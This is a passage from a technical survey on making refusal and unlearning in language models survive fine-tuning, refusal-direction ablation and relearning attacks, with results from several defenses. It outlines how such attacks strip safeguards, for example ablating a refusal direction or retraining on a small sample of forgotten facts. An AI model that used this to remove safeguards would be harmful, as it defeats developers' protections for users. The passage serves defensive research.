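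Their method trains the model to activate both directions on every harmful request. For such a request it minimizes

L = max(0, 0.5 − p_harm) + max(0, 0.5 − p_ref)

p_harm is the cosine similarity between the residual stream and the harmfulness direction at the last token of the instruction, and p_ref is the cosine similarity between the residual stream and the refusal direction just after the instruction. The loss reaches zero once both exceed 0.5. A similar loss applies to the average activation over the first 32 tokens of the reply, so that the model can still react to harm detected only during generation.

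In Llama-3.1-8B, the average harmfulness score under four jailbreaks fell from 0.43 to 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1, and over-refusal fell from 10.9% to 3.5%. Chua and colleagues then fine-tuned the defended model on harmful examples and tested it every 20 steps. After about 160 examples, it was as harmful as the undefended model. A model with ordinary refusal training on the same data resisted the fine-tuning for about as many examples.

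Two other defenses faced the same attack. Circuit breakers, which train a model to divert its activations on harmful text, partly resisted it until about 400 examples. RepBend, which alters activations more widely, kept attack success at zero throughout. But even before the attack, the RepBend model refused 87.8% of harmless questions that sound dangerous, and its instruction-following score had dropped from 0.52 to 0.27. A model that refuses this broadly has more refusal for an attack to remove, and few users would want it.

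Chua and colleagues think HARC is easy to undo because it changes only a small subspace, whereas circuit breakers change the whole residual stream at two layers. That fits the toy model, in which removing more strength takes more steps. Longer safety training can't explain the difference, since circuit breakers received only 150 updates and HARC received 4,000. But the methods also differ in their losses and training data, the comparison covers only one model, and nobody varied the size of the changed subspace on its own.

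HARC is also a poor test of backups. It is meant to make activity along either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction trigger refusal, but its loss rewards the two for being active together, and training never blocks one direction to check whether the other is enough. The two directions were more alike in the trained layers after training than before, so the method may have merged two signals instead of making each sufficient.

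### Does resistance to one attack carry over to the other?

Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) made the most direct comparison in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*. They attacked versions of Llama-3.1-8B both by fine-tuning and by permanently removing a refusal direction from the weights of one layer.

Two of the tested defenses, TAR and SEAM, were designed to resist fine-tuning. TAR simulates several steps of a fine-tuning attack during training and adjusts the original weights so that the attacked copy is still more likely to refuse than to comply. SEAM makes the gradients for harmful and harmless text point in opposite directions, so that learning to produce harmful text damages the model's other abilities.

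Kuo and colleagues added their own defense against ablation, abliteration-resistant tuning (ART). At each update, ART computes a refusal direction for every layer and finds the layer where removing that direction most increases the probability of harmful text. It then changes the original model so that harmful text becomes less probable in the ablated copy. The table gives attack success rates on the same set of harmful requests.

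| Training | After fine-tuning | After ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Released model | 76.6% | 99.0% |
| ART | 76.8% | 65.0% |
| SEAM | 73.4% | 98.0% |
| SEAM and ART | 73.6% | 78.0% |
| TAR | 50.4% | 83.0% |
| TAR and ART | 43.0% | 67.0% |

ART reduced the success of ablation by 34 points but made no difference to fine-tuning, so resistance to ablation did not carry over, at least in this case. SEAM did little against either attack. TAR helped more against fine-tuning than against ablation, and combining it with ART gave some protection against both.

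Defenses against fine-tuning are weak against ablation partly because their designers assume that an attacker must teach the model something harmful. Kuo and colleagues point out that a pretrained model already has much of the relevant knowledge. An attacker who only needs to get past refusal can ablate it without doing the training that the defense was built to resist.

The ablation figures overstate how often an attacker would succeed, because Kuo and colleagues tried 96 versions of the edit and counted a request as answered if any version worked. The effect is only moderate, since ten versions chosen in advance on other requests achieved 85% of the full success rate on average.

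TAR's results are less reliable. In another experiment in the same paper, also with Llama-3.1-8B and the same benchmark, ablation succeeded against TAR only 26% of the time, compared with 83% in the first. In that second experiment, TAR had lowered the model's MMLU score from 68.0% to 47.4%. Some of its resistance may come from this general loss of ability, which may also make the model worse at giving harmful answers.

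ART does not settle whether backups resist fine-tuning. It removes one direction from one layer at a time, so training could move refusal elsewhere instead of creating backups, as may have happened with DeepRefusal. Ablation still succeeded on 65% of requests, which would be surprising if the model had several pathways that could each produce refusal on their own. The experiment shows that training against ablation can fail to help against fine-tuning, but a model with verified backups might behave differently.

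### Making the weights hard to retrain

Developers can also leave refusal where it is and try to make the attacker's training fail. In the toy model, backups give the attacker more to remove, while this strategy aims to slow the removal or spoil the result.

Zloczower and colleagues sorted fifteen such defenses by these aims. Those that they call anchoring try to stop the model from learning harmful answers. Self-destruction allows the learning but tries to make the model lose its general ability in the process. The training objectives take four basic forms:

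| What the training protects | How it works | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| The surroundings of the released model | Keeps refusal intact under the worst small disturbance to the weights or activations | Vaccine, VAA |
| The model's activations on harmful text | Removes the structure that harmful training could use | RepNoise |
| The result of a short simulated attack | Trains the attacked copy to keep refusing, or to become useless | TAR, Booster, CTRAP |
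| A link between harmful and ordinary abilities | Makes progress on harmful text damage other skills | SEAM, SDD |

For a simulated attack, the objective looks like this:

L(θ) = L_align(θ) + λ R(θ′)

The developer will release the weights θ, and θ′ are the weights after the simulated attack. The first term keeps the released model safe and useful, and R penalizes traits the developer does not want in the attacked copy. In TAR, R penalizes a copy that prefers harmful answers, while in CTRAP it penalizes one that still works normally on harmless text.

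One of the fifteen, LoX, does almost the opposite of adding backups. It strengthens the main directions of the weight change that safety training produced. In the toy model, this corresponds to strengthening one pathway instead of adding others. A single pathway of strength 8 lasts about 90 steps, more than twice as long as four added pathways of strength 4. So concentrating refusal doesn't always make it less durable than spreading it out.

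Developers design each defense against a disturbance of a certain size or a simulated attack of a certain length. They set that limit before release, and the attacker then decides how long to train. Zloczower and colleagues tested six of the fifteen defenses, not including TAR and RepNoise, with an attack that ran for three passes through the data. Harmfulness rose in every run, by an average of 0.372 on a scale from 0 to 1. For Llama-3.1-8B at the highest learning rate, all six defended versions ended with harmfulness scores within 0.013 of the undefended version's.

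The exceptions included VAA on one model, Zephyr-7B, where harmfulness stayed low at every checkpoint. VAA trains refusal to withstand small changes to the weights and concentrates on the examples the model handles worst. In several other runs, harmfulness rose only as general ability fell, a partial success for the defense.

Backups have a similar limit, in that more pathways can delay the failure but cannot prevent it. As long as the toy model refuses, z is above 0, so the slope σ(z) is at least one half and every step takes at least 0.05 off some weight. A total strength of 16 therefore cannot last more than 320 steps, however the pathways combine.

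### Defenses that run during fine-tuning

A provider that runs the training itself can do better than delay. Suppose it adds a term to the toy model's loss that rewards refusal:

loss = log(1 + e^z) + λ log(1 + e^(−z))

The slope is now σ(z) − λ(1 − σ(z)), which is zero when z = log λ. With λ = 3, the score settles at about 1.1 and the model keeps refusing however long training lasts. An attacker with the weights would set λ to zero.

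In rough outline, SafeHold, the defense that Tian and colleagues propose, adds two terms to the customer's loss at every update. The terms use eight harmful requests and one stock refusal, which the provider chooses before it sees the customer's data. The first term keeps the model's probabilities for the first token of its reply to the eight requests close to the original model's. The second makes every token of the stock refusal more probable.

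SafeHold was tested on five models, each trained for 600 updates on 300 harmful examples. Across three sets of malicious-code requests, attack success averaged 23.05% with SafeHold, compared with 95.08% without a defense and about 47% with the best of five alternatives. Over-refusal averaged 2.73%. SafeHold's two terms worked better together than either did alone in all 15 combinations of model and test.

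The second term matters because a model can start to refuse and then comply. After fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on harmful code examples, Tian and colleagues looked at 110 harmful requests where a refusal opening still had a probability of at least 0.3. On 83 of them, the model began to refuse and then wrote harmful content, including 22 of the 32 where the opening had a probability above 0.9. The same could happen under the constrained objective that Qi, Panda and colleagues tested.

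Asif and Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, protect internal activations instead of the text of the reply. They found that fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on only 10 harmful examples weakened activity in the model's refusal subspace and also moved the subspace itself. Their method freezes the original weights and trains small modules that edit the activations, changing h to h̃. It penalizes the part of each edit that falls within the refusal subspace:

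penalty = average of ‖P(h̃ − h)‖²

P projects a vector onto the refusal subspace of the original model at that layer. Edits orthogonal to the subspace are not penalized, so the model can still learn a new task. Asif and Amiri report attack success rates comparable to those of the original models, with competitive performance on the new tasks.

RefusalGuard's penalty covers only the direct effect of each edit. An edit in an early layer could avoid the refusal subspace there but still weaken refusal by changing what later layers compute. The method also preserves only the directions that the researchers found beforehand, so it would leave any backup pathways outside that subspace unprotected.

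Both methods work only if the trainer wants to keep refusal and applies the extra terms at every update, so they suit a fine-tuning service but not open-weight models.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies compares models that differ only in how many refusal pathways they have. HARC fine-tuned its model but did not train backups into it. Coalson and Hong trained in something closer to backups but did not fine-tune the resulting model. ART defends against the removal of one direction at a time.

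A proper test would start from one base model and produce versions with one, two, four and eight independent refusal pathways. The versions should match in refusal rate, over-refusal rate and the average margin between the logits of refusal and compliance openings. If the margins differed, a model with more pathways might keep refusing through more fine-tuning only because it started with a larger margin.

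With equal margins, the possible explanations make very different predictions. In the toy model, a starting score of 4 gives these numbers of steps:

| How the pathways combine | 1 pathway | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contributions add | 50 | 25 | 12 | 6 |
| Only the strongest counts | 50 | 100 | 199 | 399 |
| Contributions add, behind one shared detector | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Real models will not match these numbers, but the direction of the trend would be informative. If durability rose with the number of pathways, that would support the case for backups. If it fell, refusal would probably depend on the pathways' combined contributions, and developers might do better to strengthen one of them. If it stayed the same, that would suggest the pathways share a weak point.

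Coalson and Hong already have two models suited to a first test. Their fail-closed Llama3-8B and its comparison model went through the same rounds of training on the same kind of data, but each round blocked all the earlier directions in the fail-closed model and only the latest one in the comparison model. Only the fail-closed model kept refusing with all ten directions removed. Researchers could choose checkpoints of the two models with similar margins and fine-tune both on the same harmful examples. The margins should match both at the first token and a few words into a harmful answer, where the fail-closed model is weak.

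For the full experiment, the number of training rounds does not reliably show how many pathways there are, because half of Llama3-8B's ten directions showed almost no activity. Researchers would have to use ablation to confirm that each pathway can produce refusal on its own and that the pathways do not all depend on one detector.

The researchers should run the same attacks on every version, over the same range of budgets and with several seeds. At each checkpoint, they could test each pathway alone to see whether the pathways fail together. Asif and Amiri found that fine-tuning can move the refusal subspace, so the researchers should re-estimate the directions at each checkpoint as well as tracking the original ones. Otherwise a pathway that had only moved would look like one that had failed.

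The attacks should also include fine-tuning on harmless data. This training doesn't target refusal, so it may damage one pathway but miss another. If backups help against fine-tuning at all, the benefit is likely to appear first with harmless data.

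## Unlearning, relearning and layered inhibitors

Unlearning is meant to remove knowledge from a model, whereas refusal training only teaches the model to withhold it. If unlearning worked perfectly, the model would relearn the knowledge no faster than a model that never had it. Most current methods fall short of this. They appear to leave the knowledge in the weights and add something that suppresses it, which raises the same question as for refusal, whether several suppressors survive retraining better than one. Researchers have run an unlearning experiment that comes close to answering it.

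### Hidden or removed

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give a strict definition of removal. Suppose a model knows that the World Health Organization dates from 1948 and not 1949. If unlearning removes this fact, the final weights should carry no trace of which year was correct:

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

Here Y is the correct answer, θ is the weights before unlearning, U(θ) is the weights afterward, and I is mutual information.

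Nobody can compute this for a real model, so Deeb and Roger use retraining as a test. They unlearn a set of independent facts, retrain the model on 628 of them and test it on 157 others. Learning the 628 facts cannot teach the model the other 157, so any of those it recovers must still have been in the weights. With Llama 3 8B, retraining recovered at least 88% of the original accuracy on facts from pretraining. This ratio slightly overstates the recovery, because guessing on four-option questions already scores 25%. If the original accuracy was 60%, guessing alone would count as a recovery of 42%.

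More recent models show the same weakness. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) attacked versions of Llama-3.1-8B that had unlearned WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions used as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. Some had been trained with representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which pushes the model's activations on unwanted text toward a random direction and keeps its activations on other text close to the original. Modest retraining raised accuracy by 27 percentage points after RMU and by 30 after an adaptive version of it. Some other versions recovered little, but only because unlearning had severely damaged their general behavior.

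Better methods may narrow the gap. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) changes the form of the weight updates and then retrains each model on a random tenth of the forgotten data. After this retraining, the forgotten text was still nearly as hard to extract with the most resistant method as from a model that had never seen it. The attack was small, and a longer one might give a different result.

### Which data brings the knowledge back

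*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) studied retraining on data that does not contain the forgotten answers themselves. The Llama-2-7B model used in the study had learned 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. The researchers made it unlearn ten of these authors and tested whether it could still give their full names.

The experiment compared two retraining sets. The first contained questions about other facts about the same ten authors, such as where they were born. The second contained questions about the full names of different authors, whom the model was supposed to remember. After 50 steps of unlearning, retraining on the first set restored none of the ten authors' names, even though the names appeared in its text. Retraining on the second set restored them within a few updates.

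Yoon and colleagues explain this by separating each answer into a template ("The full name of the author is") and the name itself. Unlearning had suppressed the template more than the name, a pattern that resembles shallow alignment. Retraining on other authors restored the template, and the model then produced the forgotten name again.

They then paraphrased the forget questions before unlearning, so that the model could not succeed by suppressing one template. After 50 steps of this, no names came back. Paraphrasing also did less damage to what the model should have remembered. On authors it was meant to retain, the overlap between its answers and the correct ones was 0.41, compared with 0.10 after ordinary unlearning. Ordinary unlearning is therefore a weak baseline, because it had already destroyed much of what it was supposed to preserve. The model had also learned these facts in fine-tuning,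 and Deeb and Roger warn that tests on such facts may overstate how well unlearning holds for facts learned in pretraining.

Yoon and colleagues also tried safety training in place of unlearning, teaching the model to refuse the questions. The same kind of retraining undid this far more easily than it undid the unlearning.

It is still unclear how different the retraining data can be from the forgotten material and still restore it. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) reports that a few forgotten or related examples fully restored WMDP knowledge, but unrelated examples did not. When Yoon and colleagues reran an older test on Harry Potter trivia, meaningless filler text restored about as much knowledge as text about the books.

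### Layered Unlearning step by step

In *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning*, Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) suggest that ordinary unlearning builds a single inhibitor, a mechanism that suppresses everything in the forget set. Retraining on any part of the set disables the inhibitor, so the rest comes back too. Their method is meant to build several inhibitors instead.

They split the forget set into k parts, called folds, and unlearn in k stages. At stage i,

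θᵢ = U(θᵢ₋₁; forget F₁ ∪ … ∪ Fᵢ; retain R ∪ Fᵢ₊₁ ∪ … ∪ Fₖ)

U is an existing unlearning method, θᵢ is the weights after stage i, and R is general material that the model should keep throughout. With three folds, A, B and C, the stages are:

| Stage | Forget | Retain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B, C and general material |
| 2 | A and B | C and general material |
| 3 | A, B and C | General material |

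The retain column matters because the model has to lose A in the first stage while still answering questions about B and C. An inhibitor that suppressed all three would fail, so the inhibitor has to be specific to A. Qian and colleagues call it I_A.

With only two folds, the model has I_A after the first stage. In the second stage it has to lose B as well, and it can do so with an inhibitor for B alone (I_B) or with one that covers both folds (I_AB). The two possibilities have different consequences:

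| Second inhibitor | Attacker retrains on B | Attacker retrains on A |
|---|---|---|
| I_AB | I_AB fails, but I_A still suppresses A | I_A and I_AB both fail, so B returns as well |
| I_B | I_B fails, but I_A still suppresses A | I_A fails, but I_B still suppresses B |

Retraining on B does not restore A in either case, but retraining on A restores B unless the model built a separate inhibitor for B. The protection can therefore work in one direction or both, and Qian and colleagues expect this to depend on the unlearning method.

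They found one example of each in very small models. The first was a classifier with 145 weights. Retraining on B raised its accuracy on A from 0.02 to 0.93 after ordinary unlearning, but only from 0.01 to 0.30 after layered unlearning. Layering did not help in the other direction, where retraining on A brought accuracy on B back to 0.93 in the ordinary model and 0.96 in the layered one.

The second model was a one-layer transformer with 4,288 weights, and here layered unlearning limited recovery in both directions. Retraining on either task raised accuracy on the other from about a third to 0.76–0.78 after ordinary unlearning, but only to 0.51–0.53 after layered unlearning. When Qian and colleagues copied the layered model's attention weights into the ordinary one, retraining on A raised accuracy on B to only 0.55 instead of 0.78, so most of the protection was in the attention weights.

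### Results in a seven-billion-parameter model

The main experiments used Zephyr-7B and three sets of multiple-choice questions: WMDP, several MMLU subjects, and the years of historical events. Qian and colleagues layered two unlearning methods, RMU and SimNPO. SimNPO directly lowers the probability of the unwanted answers. They split the questions into folds, retrained each model on some folds, and tested it on the others. The retraining attack used either the questions themselves or ordinary text on the same material.

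The table gives accuracy on WMDP, with the result for questions first and for text second. Guessing scores 25%.

| Retrained on → tested on | RMU | Layered RMU | SimNPO | Layered SimNPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C → A | 43% / 50% | 26% / 36% | 52% / 55% | 42% / 47% |
| B → A | 41% / 48% | 31% / 44% | 54% / 52% | 42% / 45% |
| C → B | 39% / 44% | 34% / 42% | 48% / 44% | 45% / 42% |
| A → B | 41% / 45% | 40% / 49% | 47% / 45% | 41% / 35% |
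| A → C | 45% / 49% | 50% / 54% | 50% / 54% | 41% / 40% |
| B → C | 46% / 48% | 50% / 54% | 54% / 53% | 40% / 41% |

To compare the models, Qian and colleagues divide the accuracy that the layered model regains by the accuracy that the ordinary one regains. They count any score below 25% as 25%. For RMU, when the attacker retrains on questions from C and tests A, the ordinary model rises from 27% to 43% and the layered one from 25% to 26%:

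recovery rate = (26 − 25) / (43 − 27) ≈ 0.06

The recovery rate is 0.48 with text instead of questions. In the opposite direction, from A to C, it is 1.33 with questions and 1.25 with text, so layering made C easier to restore. Layered RMU therefore hinders recovery only from later folds to earlier ones.

Layered SimNPO resisted relearning in both directions, with recovery rates of 0.17 to 0.79 across the WMDP attacks. But the pattern does not fit the theory very well. Fold A should be the safest because it has an inhibitor that retraining on B or C leaves intact. Instead, its recovery rates were 0.58 to 0.79, compared with 0.30 to 0.40 for C, the last fold unlearned. Each fold has only about 245 questions, so a difference of a few points in accuracy could be chance, but the gap between A and C appeared in every attack. Something other than separate inhibitors may be contributing.

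A control experiment strengthens the case for layering in RMU. Ordinary RMU pushes all the unwanted text toward one random direction, and this shared target might explain why everything returns together. Qian and colleagues tested this by giving each fold its own random direction, without layering. Retraining on C still brought A back to 40%, compared with 25% when they added the layers.

The protection weakens as the attack gets broader. In an experiment with four folds, layered RMU was retrained on three of them and tested on the first, A. Retraining on questions raised accuracy on A to 31%, compared with 47% in the ordinary model. Retraining on text raised it to 51%, compared with 55%, so very little of the protection remained. The protection held up better on historical dates, where retraining on text from the last of three folds brought accuracy on A back to 32% in the layered model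 and 58% in the ordinary one.

### What layering implies for backup mechanisms

These experiments test the central idea more directly than any of the work on refusal. Both models start from the same weights and unlearn the same facts by the same basic method, but only one receives training designed to build distinct suppressors. That layered model is harder to retrain in several directions, which supports the claim that a suppressor can survive retraining that disables others.

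It does not show that several suppressors survive an attack on all of them, because Qian and colleagues always left at least one fold out of the retraining. If an attacker retrains on every fold, the training puts pressure on I_A, I_AB and I_ABC together, and the paper's account gives no reason to expect any of them to survive. Layering might still delay the failure by giving the attacker more to undo, as extra pathways sometimes did in the toy model. To test this, researchers could hold back some questions from each fold, retrain on all the rest and compare how quickly the two models recover the answers to the held-back questions.

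An attacker would not need to know about the folds to do this. Qian and colleagues assigned the questions to folds at random, so a random sample of ten forgotten facts would have a 95% chance of including at least one from each of three equal folds. One fact per fold may be too few to disable an inhibitor, but a larger random sample would cover every fold well.

The layered inhibitors also each cover different content, whereas backup refusal pathways would all respond to the same harmful request. A closer equivalent would be a model with separate refusal mechanisms for weapons, fraud and malicious code. Retraining on fraud might then leave the other two intact. Ordinary safety training does not seem to produce separate mechanisms, since fine-tuning on general harmful examples also broke refusals of malicious-code requests. Layered training might, but nobody has tried it on refusal.

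The evidence for the inhibitors in Zephyr-7B is also indirect. Qian and colleagues infer them from which facts return after each retraining. They did not locate I_A in the model and remove it to see whether A came back, and they did not test retraining on unrelated data.

The method takes a lot of work to apply, because every stage needs its own tuning and the model has to distinguish each fold from every other. Three folds make three pairs to distinguish, and ten make 45.

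### Leaving nothing to restore

The alternative is to make sure the weights do not contain the knowledge. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) show why good behavior after unlearning is not enough. They pretrained a model with 100 million parameters on equal amounts of English and Korean text, and a second model, the oracle, on the English alone. They then trained the first model to copy the oracle's outputs on both languages until the two models' outputs were nearly indistinguishable.

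Lee and colleagues also trained a third model, starting from random weights, to copy the same outputs. All three models now behaved alike, so a test of their outputs would not have distinguished them. But when they were retrained on Korean, the model that had once known the language relearned it quickly, while the one that started from random weights learned it about as slowly as the oracle.

This suggests a defense in which a developer applies an ordinary unlearning method to a model and then distills it, which means training a fresh model to copy its outputs. The fresh model learns only from those outputs, so it picks up little of the suppressed knowledge. The defense worked with three unlearning methods, although the results were weaker where the initial unlearning had gone badly.

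Training a fresh model costs a lot, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model and repairing it by distillation:

θ_damaged = (1 − α) θ_unlearned + αβN

N is random noise on the scale of a newly initialized model. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, each weight keeps 40% of its value and receives a little noise. A larger α gives more protection but requires a longer repair. At its strongest, the method matched a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, while using 60–80% as much compute and needing labels for 0.01% of the pretraining data.

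Those results come from small models trained for the purpose. In a test with Gemma-2-2B on WMDP, the method slowed relearning but lowered the MMLU score by 4.88%, and other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect that they repaired the model too briefly, since they used only 0.015% as much data as was used in its original pretraining.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) intervened earlier, in the pretraining data. They removed documents that might teach knowledge related to biological weapons, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. A keyword list flagged suspicious documents, and in one version of the pipeline a small classifier then decided which of them to keep. The strictest filter removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents. Filtering took less than 1% of the training compute and caused no visible loss of unrelated abilities.

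The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after pretraining. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text did not restore the knowledge, though it quickly defeated circuit breakers. O'Brien and colleagues note that 10,000 steps is not much in absolute terms. They think an attacker would struggle most to get good data, since building the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000.

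Filtering has clear limits:

- **Information in the prompt.** The filtered models could answer the questions when the prompt included a passage with the answer. Circuit breakers helped against this, but no combination of defenses survived fine-tuning and supplied passages together.
- **Labeling errors.** *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) notes that one filter caught 98% of the unwanted documents, but that only 44% of what it removed was actually unwanted.
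- **Timing.** A developer has to filter before pretraining, so the method cannot repair a finished model.

Filtering seems to limit a model's knowledge but not its willingness to comply with harmful requests, which is its most important limitation for refusal. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another group had trained on data filtered for toxic and harmful text, and these did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. Their explanation is that dangerous biology depends on precise facts found in a small share of documents, while a model needs no such facts to attempt to comply with a harmful request. Filtering does not make refusal more durable, but it can limit what an attacker gains by removing it.

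### When the unwanted knowledge has backups

Redundancy can also work against the developer. In unlearning, the developer has to disable every route to the knowledge, while an attacker needs to restore only one. This reverses the situation with redundant refusal, where the attacker has to disable every pathway.

In *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025) tested whether repetition makes facts harder to unlearn. They pretrained small models, with 20 to 210 million parameters, on 10,000 invented biographies and showed some of the biographies ten times as often as others. After unlearning, the smallest model answered fewer than 20% of questions correctly about either group. When given the beginning of a biography to complete, it was about 20 points more accurate on those it had seen more often. Questions revealed less of what larger models retained, since their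 answers got worse while their completions stayed accurate. In OLMo-7B, rare real facts were also easier to unlearn than common ones.

Krishnan and colleagues also trained a model to answer "I don't know". Its accuracy in completing the biographies never fell below 98%, so this training had removed almost none of its knowledge of them.

Repetition may lead a model to store a fact in more places, or to store it more strongly in one place. Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, found that facts learned from several paraphrases were easier to unlearn than facts learned from a single sentence. Perhaps different wordings lead the model to store a fact in one general form instead of tying it to a particular sentence. They also found that facts were harder to remove when they came from passages containing other material the model had to keep.

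There is more direct evidence that some facts have backups. *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons* (2023) borrowed the term degeneracy from biology for different neurons that can express the same fact. Each may also help store other facts, so deleting one can damage those too. *Cracking Factual Knowledge* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea to groups of neurons. In GPT-2, suppressing some of a fact's groups lowered the probability of the correct answer by 9.32% on average, while suppressing all of them lowered it by 55.60%. Most of the drop came when the last group was suppressed, as with synthetic lethal genes. The search kept only groups that could express the fact by themselves, so these figures do not show how common such backups are.

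A model can also work out a forgotten fact from others. If it has forgotten where Ada was born but knows that Ben is her twin and was born in Lyon, it can infer that she was born there too. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) maps these routes of inference as a graph and looks for a minimum cut, the smallest set of links whose removal breaks every route. Here it would be enough to unlearn either that Ben is her twin or where he was born. If the model could also infer Ada's birthplace from her school records, the developer would have to break that route too.

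Developers can also keep the backups from forming. *Beyond Data Filtering* describes training methods that confine unwanted knowledge to chosen weights, which the developer later deletes. Training on text labeled as dangerous changes only those weights. The methods tolerate some labeling errors because part of what the model learns from unlabeled dangerous text ends up in the same weights. Fail-closed training, by contrast, spreads refusal out.
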